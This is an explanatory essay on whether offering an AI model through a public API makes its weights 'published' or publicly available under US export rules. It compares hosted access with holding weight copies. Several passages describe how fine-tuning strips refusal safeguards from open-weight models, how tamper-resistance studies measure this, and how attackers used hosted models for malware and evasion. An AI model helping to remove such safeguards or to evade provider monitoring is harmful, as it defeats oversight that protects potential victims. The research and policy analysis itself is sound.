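# Whether wide API access to an AI capability counts as public availability of model weights

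## The question and the three forms it takes

Many rules exempt what the public can already get, or treat it more lightly than what only a few people have. What counts as getting something is usually clear for a book or a machine tool, but less clear for artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies with the most capable models mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Millions of people may use such a model in a day without any of them having a copy. Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether the public then "has" the model, and the answer determines whether some rules apply. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the issue arose in US export law in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

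### What the public uses and what the company keeps

An AI model is a program that turns what a user types into text, computer code or an image through a long series of mathematical operations. The weights are the numbers that determine how much each operation counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, described how training sets these numbers in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A new model's output is close to meaningless. During training, the model processes large amounts of data while an algorithm repeatedly scores its output and adjusts the weights until the output is good. The finished weights are stored in a file, which is the scarce part of the model because developers often publish the rest of the design or competitors can work it out. BIS noted that making this file for an advanced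 model took thousands of advanced chips and several months or more, whereas copying it takes ordinary computer equipment.

Running a model means loading its weights onto suitable chips and computing an output from an input. Anyone who has the weights can do this on their own or rented machines. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, and closed-weight if the developer keeps them, however many people use the model.

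Most people reach a closed-weight model through a website, an app, or an application programming interface (API), which is a fixed way for one program to send requests to another. A customer's program sends text and a key that identifies the account, and the provider's servers run the model on the text and return the answer. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, wrote in a July 2024 report on open weights that users submit inputs and receive outputs but "cannot directly access the weights themselves".

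The provider can also place controls between the user and the model. It can require an email address, a payment card or proof of identity before opening an account. It can filter each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. It can log both, cap the number of requests, close an account, or withdraw the model altogether. An API does not include these controls automatically, and a careless provider may use very few of them.

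Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training that adapts a finished model, for instance to a language poorly covered in the original data. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune them at will, but some providers also sell fine-tuning through an API. The customer uploads examples, and the provider does the training and keeps the altered weights. Access therefore comes in degrees. SIIA (2024), a trade association of software and information companies, cited a scale that runs from a fully closed model through hosted access, API access and API fine-tuning to available weights, and then to weights released with data and code, with or without restrictions on use. The provider still has the only copy of the weights at every point on that scale before "weights available".

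### Export control in outline

Congress gave the president power over exports of sensitive goods and know-how in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department exercises most of that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by the congressional audit office GAO, explains that the department keeps a Commerce Control List and can require a licence before anyone exports an item on it. A licence is BIS's permission to export or carry out some other regulated activity. According to BIS's *Part 730*, the overview that opens the regulations, only a relatively small percentage of the exports they cover need a licence application, because many products are not on the list or need a licence for only a few destinations.

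The list controls "items", which BIS's *Determine what is subject to the EAR* describes as "commodities, software, and technology". Commodities are physical goods, such as chips. BIS defines software as a collection of programs fixed in some tangible medium, and technology as the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, whether in a blueprint, a formula or a conversation. A file of weights does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It is not a list of instructions, and an engineer could not learn how to build something by reading it. BIS classified the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models as technology when it added them to the list in January 2025.

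That listing is no longer in effect. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, GAO found a year later that the rule was still in the regulations, and Gayed (2026) reported its formal repeal in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. The rule is still a useful example of how a regulator addressed weights and hosted access in the same document.

"Export" also has a broader meaning in the EAR than in ordinary speech. If an engineer in Ohio demonstrates controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same room, BIS treats that as an export. Whether a model that answers a foreigner's question has transferred controlled technology is a separate and contested matter. BIS can write rules that address remote use. In November, BIS (2026) issued one for advanced chips, to stop customers from getting round shipping restrictions by renting computing power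 in third countries. The licence still applies to physical hardware. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. It does not cover access to models.

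### Why rules exempt what is already available

The oldest reason is futility. A history from the National Academies Press traces it to the years after the Second World War, when American officials saw that an embargo would not work if buyers could get the same goods freely elsewhere. The United States and its allies set up a joint committee in 1949 to run the embargo. Congress has since included the point in the US Code's *Statement of policy* (2019) on export controls, which states that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective at keeping anyone from getting them. BIS reasoned in the same way in 2025 when it decided not to control the weights of models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computational operations. Copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers had similar models, so a control would have achieved nothing.

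Export controls also burden domestic trade. The same US Code section allows them only after the government has fully considered their effect on the US economy, and requires it to keep assessing their effect on American competitiveness. If a foreign buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere, a licence requirement loses the domestic seller a sale and denies the buyer nothing. Futile controls therefore usually burden trade, though a control could also be futile without burdening trade much, or burden trade heavily and still work.

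Freedom of speech is a separate reason to exempt information from export controls, and it applies even where a control would be effective. Scientists, teachers and publishers address foreigners all the time, and requiring a licence first would make them get the government's permission to speak. US export law therefore generally does not control published information, though it has its own definition of "published". This reason covers even a new discovery that foreigners could not find elsewhere, provided its author makes it public. It does not obviously help a company that sells a model's answers but keeps the weights secret, since that company has chosen not to publish them.

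The reasons therefore do not all require the same evidence. Showing futility requires evidence of what a determined buyer could do by other routes, while showing publication requires evidence of what someone has released.

### The item test and the capability test

There are two ways to judge availability. The *item test* is whether the public can obtain the thing itself, here the weights. The *capability test* is whether the public can already get the same results by some means. A capability is what a person can do with a model, no matter who holds the file.

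For most of the history of export control, asking who possessed a technology and asking who had access to its capability gave much the same answer, because anyone who wanted what a machine tool does had to get one. With a hosted model, people can use the capability without having the weights. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) described what a hosted model sends abroad as "access to capability rather than possession of technology", and doubted whether a system built to control things can govern capabilities.

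The item test is easier to apply than the capability test, because a regulator only has to check whether anyone can download the file. Under the capability test, the regulator has to decide which ways of getting the capability count (other hosted models, open-weight models, a hired expert) and how close the results must be to qualify as "the same".

### Three questions

The remark that an AI capability is "already public" can express any of three claims, and a person making it may not have noticed which. As questions, they are:

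- **A.** Does serving a model to anyone who signs up make that model's own weights public?
- **B.** If a capability is on offer through APIs, is that a reason to free weights that carry it?
- **C.** Is it a reason to leave hosted access to another model uncontrolled?

Three hypothetical models, Heron, Plover and Teal, come from three American companies. Each can break into the control software of waterworks and succeeds on about 60 of 100 test systems. A hypothetical rule requires one licence to send the weights of any model this capable abroad and another to let foreigners use such a model remotely, but it exempts whatever is "already available to the public". Heron's developer opened an API before the rule existed and serves the model to anyone with an email address and a payment card. Plover's developer has never offered its model to anyone and now wants to sell a copy of the weights to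 a firm overseas. Teal's developer wants to open an API to customers everywhere, as Heron's did.

Question A concerns Heron's weights file. A hundred thousand customers have accounts, but none of them has the weights, even if they have saved a million of the model's answers. Under the item test, the weights are clearly not public. They would be public only if the drafters provided that a model's weights count as available whenever its service is. Heron's developer could then send the file anywhere without a licence because it had sold subscriptions.

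Plover's developer raises question B. It argues that foreigners can already attack waterworks with Heron, so one more copy of the same ability changes nothing. The capability test at least allows this argument, but its success depends on what the regulator compares. If only the score matters, Plover may be exported, because both models score 60. But after an attack, Heron's developer can read its logs, tighten the filter and close the attacker's account, while nobody oversees the buyer of Plover's weights, who can also fine-tune them to perform better. A regulator who counts those differences will probably refuse.

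Question C, which concerns Teal, compares two services of the same kind. A foreign customer whom Teal turns away can open a Heron account in a few minutes, so a licence requirement on Teal costs its developer business and protects hardly any waterworks. The futility argument is most persuasive here, but it can still fail on the facts. Heron's filters might block nine in ten attack requests while Teal has no filters, in which case Heron would not give the public what Teal would. Or the regulator might be about to bring Heron under the same rule.

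Answering yes to A does not settle the question for the other two models. If the drafters treat Heron's weights as public, Plover's weights are still a different file that no outsider has seen, and the legal status of Heron's file does not affect what Teal's service would add.

Answering yes to B does not make Heron's weights public either. The same reasoning would exempt them, but only while the capability is on offer. If Heron's developer shuts the service down next month, the exemption ends, at least for copies that have not yet left. By contrast, people who have downloaded weights keep their copies even if the developer stops offering them.

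The step from B to C is much shorter. A copy gives its holder nearly everything that hosted access would, and more, so a regulator who let Plover's file go abroad while demanding a licence for an equal service would be restricting the form of access that gives less. The two answers can still differ when the models do. If Teal could break into 90 of the 100 systems, Heron's presence on the market might be a reason to lift the controls on Plover but no reason to lift those on Teal.

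The step from C to B needs the most care, because both arguments start from the same fact about Heron. The regulator can let Teal's API open this week and order it shut the next, but it cannot reverse a release of Plover's weights because, as NTIA observed, a developer cannot take back access to released weights once people have copies. Answering yes to C also does not change the answer to A, since letting people use Teal does not give anyone a copy of Heron's weights file or Teal's.

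The 2025 BIS rule shows that the three questions are separate in practice. Under the rule, the answer to A is no, because it defined a closed-weight model as one whose weights were not published and required a licence for the weights of such models above the 10²⁶ threshold, however widely people used the models through an API. On B, BIS exempted closed weights less powerful than the best open-weight model, so a capability offered only through APIs did not exempt any weights. The rule placed no new restrictions on hosted access to any model. BIS chose this because it wanted people around the world to keep using the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places, not because it had compared one service with another, as question C would require.

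BIS chose an open-weight model as the yardstick because it reasoned that nobody bent on misuse would divert weaker closed weights when they could download stronger ones for free. That reasoning applies only if the stronger model's weights are available. Someone who could use Heron only through an API would still have a motive to steal Plover's weights.

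## What a copy of the weights gives that hosted access does not

A customer with an API account and a person with a copy of the weights can get the same answer to the same question from the same model. But the person with the copy can also change the model, keep using it if the provider goes out of business, and give copies to others. The provider cannot log, filter or ban that person's use, or control it through prices or terms.

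### Selling use without giving copies

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with small versions, and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse, as it later told NTIA. A year later it offered GPT-3, a much more capable model, only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. The first was that selling access would pay for its research. The second was that the models were so large that hardly anyone except big companies could have run them, so an API would reach more people than a download. The third, and the only one about safety, was that OpenAI could not predict what people would do with GPT-3 and wanted to be able to change who had access if harmful uses turned up. The second reason implies that weights can be public and still be of little use to most people, which remains partly true.

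*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and gave a theory of it. A file of weights is information that people can inspect, copy and pass on, but it is also a tool when run on the right computer. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Laboratories that print DNA to order do something similar by screening each order and keeping the printer.

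Shevlane doubted that a developer could get the same control by publishing part of a system and holding back the rest. Microsoft researchers had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output they thought was often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Structured access avoids this with rules on who may use the model and for what, backed by measures that stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to get around them.

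Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, drew up a six-level scale of access much like the one SIIA cited. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argued in *Beyond Release* that such scales overlook the difference between release, which determines whether a part of a system is available, and access, which depends on whether people have the hardware, money and skill to use it. A fully released model can therefore still be out of reach for most of the people who might want it.

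### Closing an account

Once a provider stops accepting a customer's API key, the customer can no longer use the model and has no copy of it to fall back on. Providers do this on a large scale. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. That figure covers every kind of breach of the company's terms, including its rules on which countries it serves, so it is a poor guide to how many users were dangerous. Some of the bans were mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans.

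Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It covers only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to work out the attackers' methods. In two thirds of the accounts, attackers used Claude models to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and in 54 they used them to move around inside a network after breaking in. A provider can also withdraw a model from everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

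Banning an account, though, may not keep out the person behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. Other people never use an account of their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes a trade in resold access, with many buyers in China, where people cannot officially use Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. A banned user may also have access to other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation.

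Banning a user does not take back what the model has already produced, so someone who used Claude to write malware still has the malware. But the ban makes that person's next request harder, and the provider can keep doing this for as long as it runs the service. A developer that has published its weights can't do the same, because people running their own copies don't need an account.

### Watching what people do

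A provider ordinarily has to process the text of a request to answer it, so it can also check the text for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, however, espionage and extortion campaigns may become visible only when a classifier can look across many requests, because each request might look like ordinary programming work. Anthropic therefore began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days when it launched Fable 5, even for business customers whose data it had previously deleted straight away. Automated systems search the stored text for patterns. By default no employee can read it, but a small group of approved reviewers may do so in some circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and the system logs each access.

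Anthropic's September 2026 threat report illustrates what a provider can learn from this kind of monitoring, although its cases mostly involved older models than Fable 5. In one case, a group that the company linked to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking operation associated with the Russian state, used Claude to automate most of its work, from phishing emails to rebuilding malware whenever security software detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among the group's targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, the model's developer would have seen none of this and had nothing to share with the authorities.

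How much a provider sees depends on its agreements with customers. In 2026, large customers objected to providers storing their data, which made it difficult for many banks and other regulated businesses to use the models. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets customers keep the monitoring records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software still searches the records for misuse, but the customer's staff review whatever it flags. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which describes the policy after the release of Fable 5.2 in November, 30-day storage remains the default, and eligible customers can get a temporary exemption until the new system is ready.

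OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised eligible API customers that the company would keep no prompts or answers after processing them. OpenAI was testing software that looks for patterns across a customer's requests and sends the company only a short signal about the type of activity, without the text. A provider of hosted access can therefore hold anything from a month of conversations to a category label. Even under the most private arrangement, it can run automated checks on each request as it arrives, which a developer cannot do for a copy running on somebody else's hardware.

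### Deciding what may be changed

The filters on Fable 5, which are separate programs from the model, screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). The older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead. At the launch in June, Anthropic said this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions. It also launched Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the filters removed, for a small group of approved organisations.

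The public could sign up for Fable 5, and most of what people did with it worked as well as it would have on Mythos 5. But in Anthropic's tests, which did not include attempts to get round the filters, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks. Someone with the weights could leave the filters out. A regulator that treated open sign-up for Fable 5 as public access to everything the weights could do would be counting abilities that the service was designed to withhold. Hosted safeguards are imperfect, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* concedes that probably no provider can make them perfect today. A regulator would therefore have to measure how much they withhold in practice.

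The developer of an open-weight model cannot count on users to install filters, so it has to put its safeguards into the weights, usually by training the model to refuse certain requests. But anyone with a copy can train the model further. In each step of this fine-tuning, the computer runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that researchers had consistently undone existing safeguards within several hundred steps, and often sooner.

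O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out from the start by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), after removing documents that seemed to deal with biological threats. The stricter of their two filters removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and about as well on other subjects. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on some 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, with no harmful purpose, quickly weakened one of those earlier safeguards but did not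 restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can keep working after someone else has the weights, but only to a limited extent. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run many more. They think good training text may be harder to get, since the test materials they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to create. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it with the question. They were also small and had no chatbot training, and the tests covered factual knowledge, which is easier to leave out than a general skill such as programming.

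The number itself also calls for caution. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit used to try nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, cites research in which inventors often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while tests by other people find that the best withstand several hundred. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filter, and they say that different attacks would probably extract more from their models.

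Even a filter that worked perfectly would take the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A provider that hosts its model can be more selective. O'Brien and colleagues suggest it could connect a filtered model to a restricted library of scientific texts only for customers it trusts.

### Keeping the model running

Customers can lose a hosted model, or the terms on which they used it, through no fault of their own. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic told subscribers they would have it at no extra cost for two weeks and would then have to buy credits until the company had more computing capacity. Business customers who had been promised that Anthropic would store nothing had to give up that promise or stay with older models. Some of them later got an exemption, which Anthropic says it may withdraw. OpenAI likewise reserves the right, in its developer documentation, to make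 particular models ineligible for its no-storage terms.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can keep running the same version for as long as the hardware lasts. Solaiman and colleagues count this stability among the main benefits of running a model locally, and in June 2026 it became a selling point. The day after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that any business could download and run on its own machines. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) interpret the timing as deliberate and note that Palantir, an American defence contractor, was urging customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

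A downloaded copy keeps working, but it stays as it was on the day of the download. Getting a better version requires another download, if the developer publishes one. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open-weight models tended to be six to twelve months behind closed ones, so a customer who wants continuity may have to accept a weaker model. Many holders also depend on a company that rents them the computers to run their copies, although they can move the file to another company if they have to.

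### Copying the copy

Weights are easy to copy, and a developer cannot recall them once they are out. Shevlane pointed out that even carefully chosen recipients can pass them on. The overseas firm that wants to buy Plover's weights might be entirely trustworthy but still employ someone who would leak them.

Developers can also use a copy of the weights to build new models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that in June 2026 Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model it had built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore's national model and the K2-Think model from the United Arab Emirates are also built on Qwen. All three could still be used if Alibaba stopped offering Qwen.

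People can share or resell an API key, but every request made with it still runs on the provider's servers, and the key stops working when the provider cancels it. Users can weaken this control by distilling the hosted model into one of their own, though that model may not closely match the original. The provider's control also depends on its security, because thieves could steal the weights.

### What it takes to run the file

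Holding the weights of a large model is still some way from being able to use it. The chips that run the model need enough memory to hold every parameter. To work out how much, multiply the number of parameters by the number of bits that store each one, and divide by eight to get bytes. For a model with one trillion parameters at 4 bits each:

10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 500 GB

Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator (a chip built for this kind of computation), has 80 GB of memory, so 500 GB of weights need at least seven. At the price of about $25,000 each that Solaiman and colleagues used in early 2025, seven would cost about $175,000 before servers, electricity and staff. A running model also needs working memory, for which they allow roughly 20 per cent more, raising the total to 600 GB and eight accelerators. These figures assume four-bit weights, a compressed format that can reduce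 quality somewhat. At 16 bits, which is common in training, the weights alone would take up 2,000 GB and need 25 accelerators.

Solaiman and colleagues did a similar calculation for a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At 16 bits, its 405 billion parameters occupy 810 GB, so running it takes 11 accelerators, or 12 if users submit the longest texts the model can handle. The accelerators alone would cost about $300,000. Small models are much easier to run. One version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has 8 billion parameters and runs on a personal computer.

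Other companies can close most of this gap. A hosting company that owns the accelerators downloads an open-weight model and sells access to it through an API, just as the developer of a closed model would. In early 2025, API access to Llama 3.1 405B cost $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens, so a customer could try it for a few dollars without buying hardware. Usage figures suggest that many people reach open models through a service. OpenRouter passes customers' requests on to many different models. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models made up about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter in 2026, up from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024. The figure does not separate the developers' own services from those of other hosts.

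Someone who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company is much like a customer of a closed model. The host can log requests, add filters and close the account. But any other company with enough accelerators can offer the same model, perhaps without filters, and a customer with a larger budget can rent machines and run it themselves. A determined user would lose access only if every host and every company that rents out suitable computers refused to serve them. The price of the hardware is therefore a poor measure of how far a release has spread a capability.

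Hosted fine-tuning gives customers of a closed model some of the freedom to adapt it that they would have with a copy of the weights. OpenAI's API already let customers train on their own examples in 2020. For a small company this may be more useful than the weights. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, which would fill 41 H100s and cost about a million dollars, although methods that adjust only a small part of a model need far less. But the customer cannot take the altered model elsewhere, and the provider can examine the training examples, reject them, run the model behind its usual filters and delete it later. Shevlane suggested that developers could vet every proposed change in this way.

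### The case for holding a copy

Most people who want weights have ordinary reasons. When OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would publish its first open-weight model since GPT-2, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that customers' requests included fine-tuning for specialised tasks, running models on their own premises and full control over data (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Privacy is probably the most common of these. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to anyone. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of Fable 5 because of the 30-day data retention rule. The newer no-storage arrangements reduce this concern, but Willing pointed out that a provider can delete every prompt while other data from the same session stays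 on its infrastructure and under the laws of its country. Running the model locally avoids this, but it also means that nobody outside can tell whether the user is a hospital or a criminal. Solaiman and colleagues list the privacy as a benefit and the lack of monitoring as a risk.

A copy of the weights lets researchers look at what happens inside a model as it works, change one part to see what that does, and repeat a test on exactly the same version years later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts more open research and testing among the advantages of open weights, but also lists 16 unsolved problems in making such models safe. Much of what people know about how safeguards fail comes from this kind of work. *TamperBench* could test 21 models because the weights of each one could be altered, and O'Brien and colleagues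 published their filtered models so that others could study them.

Shevlane thought hosted services could still offer some of these benefits. An outside researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model's internal workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. This would suit a planned study better than open-ended exploration, and the developer would still decide who may investigate its product.

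The same complaint applies to structured access as a whole, because it lets the companies that sell a powerful technology make the decisions about it. Shevlane answered that publishing the weights would not give the public those decisions either. Each person could use the model as they liked but would have no say in how anyone else used it, and people who already had money, data or legal authority might gain the most. For example, an employer can use AI to monitor its workers, who cannot use the same system to monitor their employer. Shevlane wanted governments or independent bodies to set the terms on which companies give access. That would resolve the complaint about power, but it would do little for a foreign customer who wants a copy because a government might order the service to stop.

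## What counts as published

Opening an API to Heron does not publish the model's weights, mainly because subscribers never receive them. The textual argument that it does is that the EAR list subscriptions among their examples of publication, and an API account looks a lot like a subscription. If that argument succeeded, Heron's developer would need no licence to send the weights abroad, because the EAR generally do not control published information.

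### Three definitions

BIS's definition is in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. Unclassified technology or software counts as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The regulation gives five examples:

- subscriptions open to any individual who wants to obtain or buy the information;
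- libraries and other collections open to the public;
- unlimited distribution at a conference, trade show or similar event that the interested public can attend;
- unlimited distribution in any other form, including posting on a public website;
- submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or the like to editors, conference organisers or certain researchers, if the author intends it to become public once accepted.

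Weights that anyone can download fit the website example easily. The last example might cover weights that a developer sends to foreign researchers shortly before a planned release, although its wording suits academic papers better.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted this wording in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). One commenter had called internet posting a loophole, since a website may be obscure and the rule sets no minimum time for a file to stay up. Another had warned of intentional abuse. BIS kept the wording and confirmed that whatever meets the definition is not subject to the EAR. A developer can therefore take its own weights outside the EAR by posting them, without asking BIS first.

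Two kinds of published material stay under the EAR: some encryption software, and files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame. Weights resemble the gun files in that a machine can use them directly. BIS could write a similar exception for weights, but the text in force in August 2026 had none, and BIS had last amended the section in April 2024. In November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) amended other rules in the same part of the regulations, but its summary mentions no change to the meaning of "published".

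BIS took its wording largely from international agreements, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries keep common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, and control them through their own laws. The Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempts dual-use technology and software from control if it is "in the public domain", meaning that it has been made available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Under a note to the definition, copyright does not count as such a restriction. The definition has no list of examples, so the subscription argument has no basis in it.

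A model might also fall outside the Wassenaar lists for a reason unrelated to publication. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that "technology" in the Wassenaar sense could conceivably include fully trained models. But the lists control technology only if a listed item requires it to reach the controlled level of performance, and a general-purpose chatbot may not be required for any such item.

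The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the US State Department uses to control weapons and technical data about them, have a narrower definition. According to Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*, information is in the ITAR "public domain" only if the public can get it through one of eight channels. These include bookstores, libraries, patents and subscriptions, and the wording on subscriptions is almost the same as in the EAR. Unlimited release in any other form counts only after the responsible government department has approved it.

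The ITAR list does not mention websites, and Export Law Blog reported that the State Department once held, for that reason, that pictures on the internet were not in the public domain. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source*, people can make ITAR information public only through the listed channels or with the State Department's authorisation, whereas under the EAR anyone can make information public unless bound by something like a non-disclosure agreement. Posting a design online can therefore be enough to make it public if it is for a civilian machine part, but may not be if it is for a missile part.

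### The subscription argument

The best argument that a public API publishes a model goes like this:

1. Under the EAR, a subscription open to anyone is a way of publishing something.
2. An API account is a subscription open to anyone.
3. So a developer that offers a model through a public API has published the model.

Charging for API access doesn't weaken this argument, because the current EAR definition expressly allows people to "purchase" the information and sets no limit on the price. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), from an association of research universities, reproduces an older version of the EAR that did set a limit. Software and information then counted as published when they were available for free or for no more than the cost of copying and distributing them. A company selling API access at a profit would have struggled to meet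 that condition.

It is harder to show that an API is open to "any individual". Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, do not offer their models in China, and excluding countries restricts who may subscribe. Bans for misconduct matter less, since a library that bans readers for damaging books is still public. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* describes a public website as one with "no access controls", which would rule out anything that needs an API key. That description cannot be right for every channel, because the EAR accept subscriptions and a journal's paywall is also an access control.

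A provider could remove the difficulty by accepting customers from everywhere. If Heron's developer did this and turned nobody away, the argument would depend on what the developer publishes when it sells a subscription.

The regulation covers subscriptions open "to any individual who desires to obtain or purchase the published information". Journal subscribers obtain the articles but not the referees' reports or the editor's unpublished files, and a large readership would not make those published. Similarly, under the general condition, technology or software counts as published when the public can get that same technology or software. In all five examples, someone receives the information itself. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* makes the related point that export controls in general developed around separate transfers of an identifiable item and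 fit poorly with a service that anyone can call at any time.

So "subscriptions are a form of publication" is true only of what the subscribers get.

### What Heron's subscribers get

API subscribers cannot pass on the weights because they never receive them. As Rozenshtein points out, the weights never leave the developer's servers. A developer that keeps its weights secret has restricted their dissemination about as tightly as anyone can, and adding a hundred thousand subscribers would not loosen that restriction.

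Recent writing on export controls uses these terms the same way. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, treats "published" weights as weights that developers no longer control. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, contrasts publicly available weights with the private weights of companies that sell access through APIs. BIS made the same distinction in its 2025 rule.

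Treating wide API access as publication of the weights would also have an odd result. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model, so Fable's open sign-up would have published the weights of Mythos too, even though Anthropic offered Mythos only to approved organisations.

Subscribers may get some software, such as an app or a small program that sends their requests in the right format, and Heron's developer may well have published that. But the developer has not published the program that runs the model, just as a bank that lets anyone download its app has not published the software in its data centre.

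Subscribers certainly get the model's answers. Providers' terms commonly let customers share the answers but forbid using them to train competing models. The ban is mostly a limit on use, so the words "restrictions upon its further dissemination" may not exclude the answers. If anything about a hosted model counts as published, it is probably its answers.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that model outputs often do not count as published either. Many answers repeat material already public, and those can qualify for the exemption. But a model can also combine scattered facts into something nobody has published. When it does, the provider creates content for one recipient, while both the EAR and the ITAR require distribution to the public at large. The article adds that some training material from public websites may meet the EAR standard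 but fail the stricter ITAR one.

In tests reported in the same article, the Law Reform Institute and an expert who had analysed ITAR classifications for the State Department asked public models from four leading US developers about several categories of weapons. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get round the models' safeguards. They did not build anything, so they could not check whether the information was accurate, and they describe the result as a proof of concept.

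Just Security's conclusion seems right for most new answers, but delivery to one person at a time cannot be the whole reason, because libraries and bookshops also supply published books to one reader at a time. A better reason is that a book exists before a reader asks for it, and the next reader can have the same one. A model's answer does not exist until somebody asks, and the next person may word the question differently and get a different one. But if Heron gave the same working attack program to everyone who typed a certain well-known sentence, its service would be hard to tell apart from a web page with the program on it. Even then, the developer would have published the attack program but not Heron itself.

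A customer can also publish an answer by posting it on a public website, but that does not publish the weights either.

### A defence for Anthropic?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, which made the question practical. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, describes the definition of "published" as a "plausible out" for the company. According to the essay, software that has been widely disseminated is exempt. The essay compares this exemption with one in US sanctions law for "informational materials", such as books and films, and traces both to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

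The essay's brief argument that Anthropic has published Fable skips a difficulty. The regulation requires that the public can get the software and pass it on without restriction, and wide use of a service does not show that. The essay later stresses that a Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. This supports its main argument, that using a hosted model is not an export because nothing controlled reaches the user. But it undermines the claim that the model is published, because customers who receive no part of Fable are not evidence that the public can get it.

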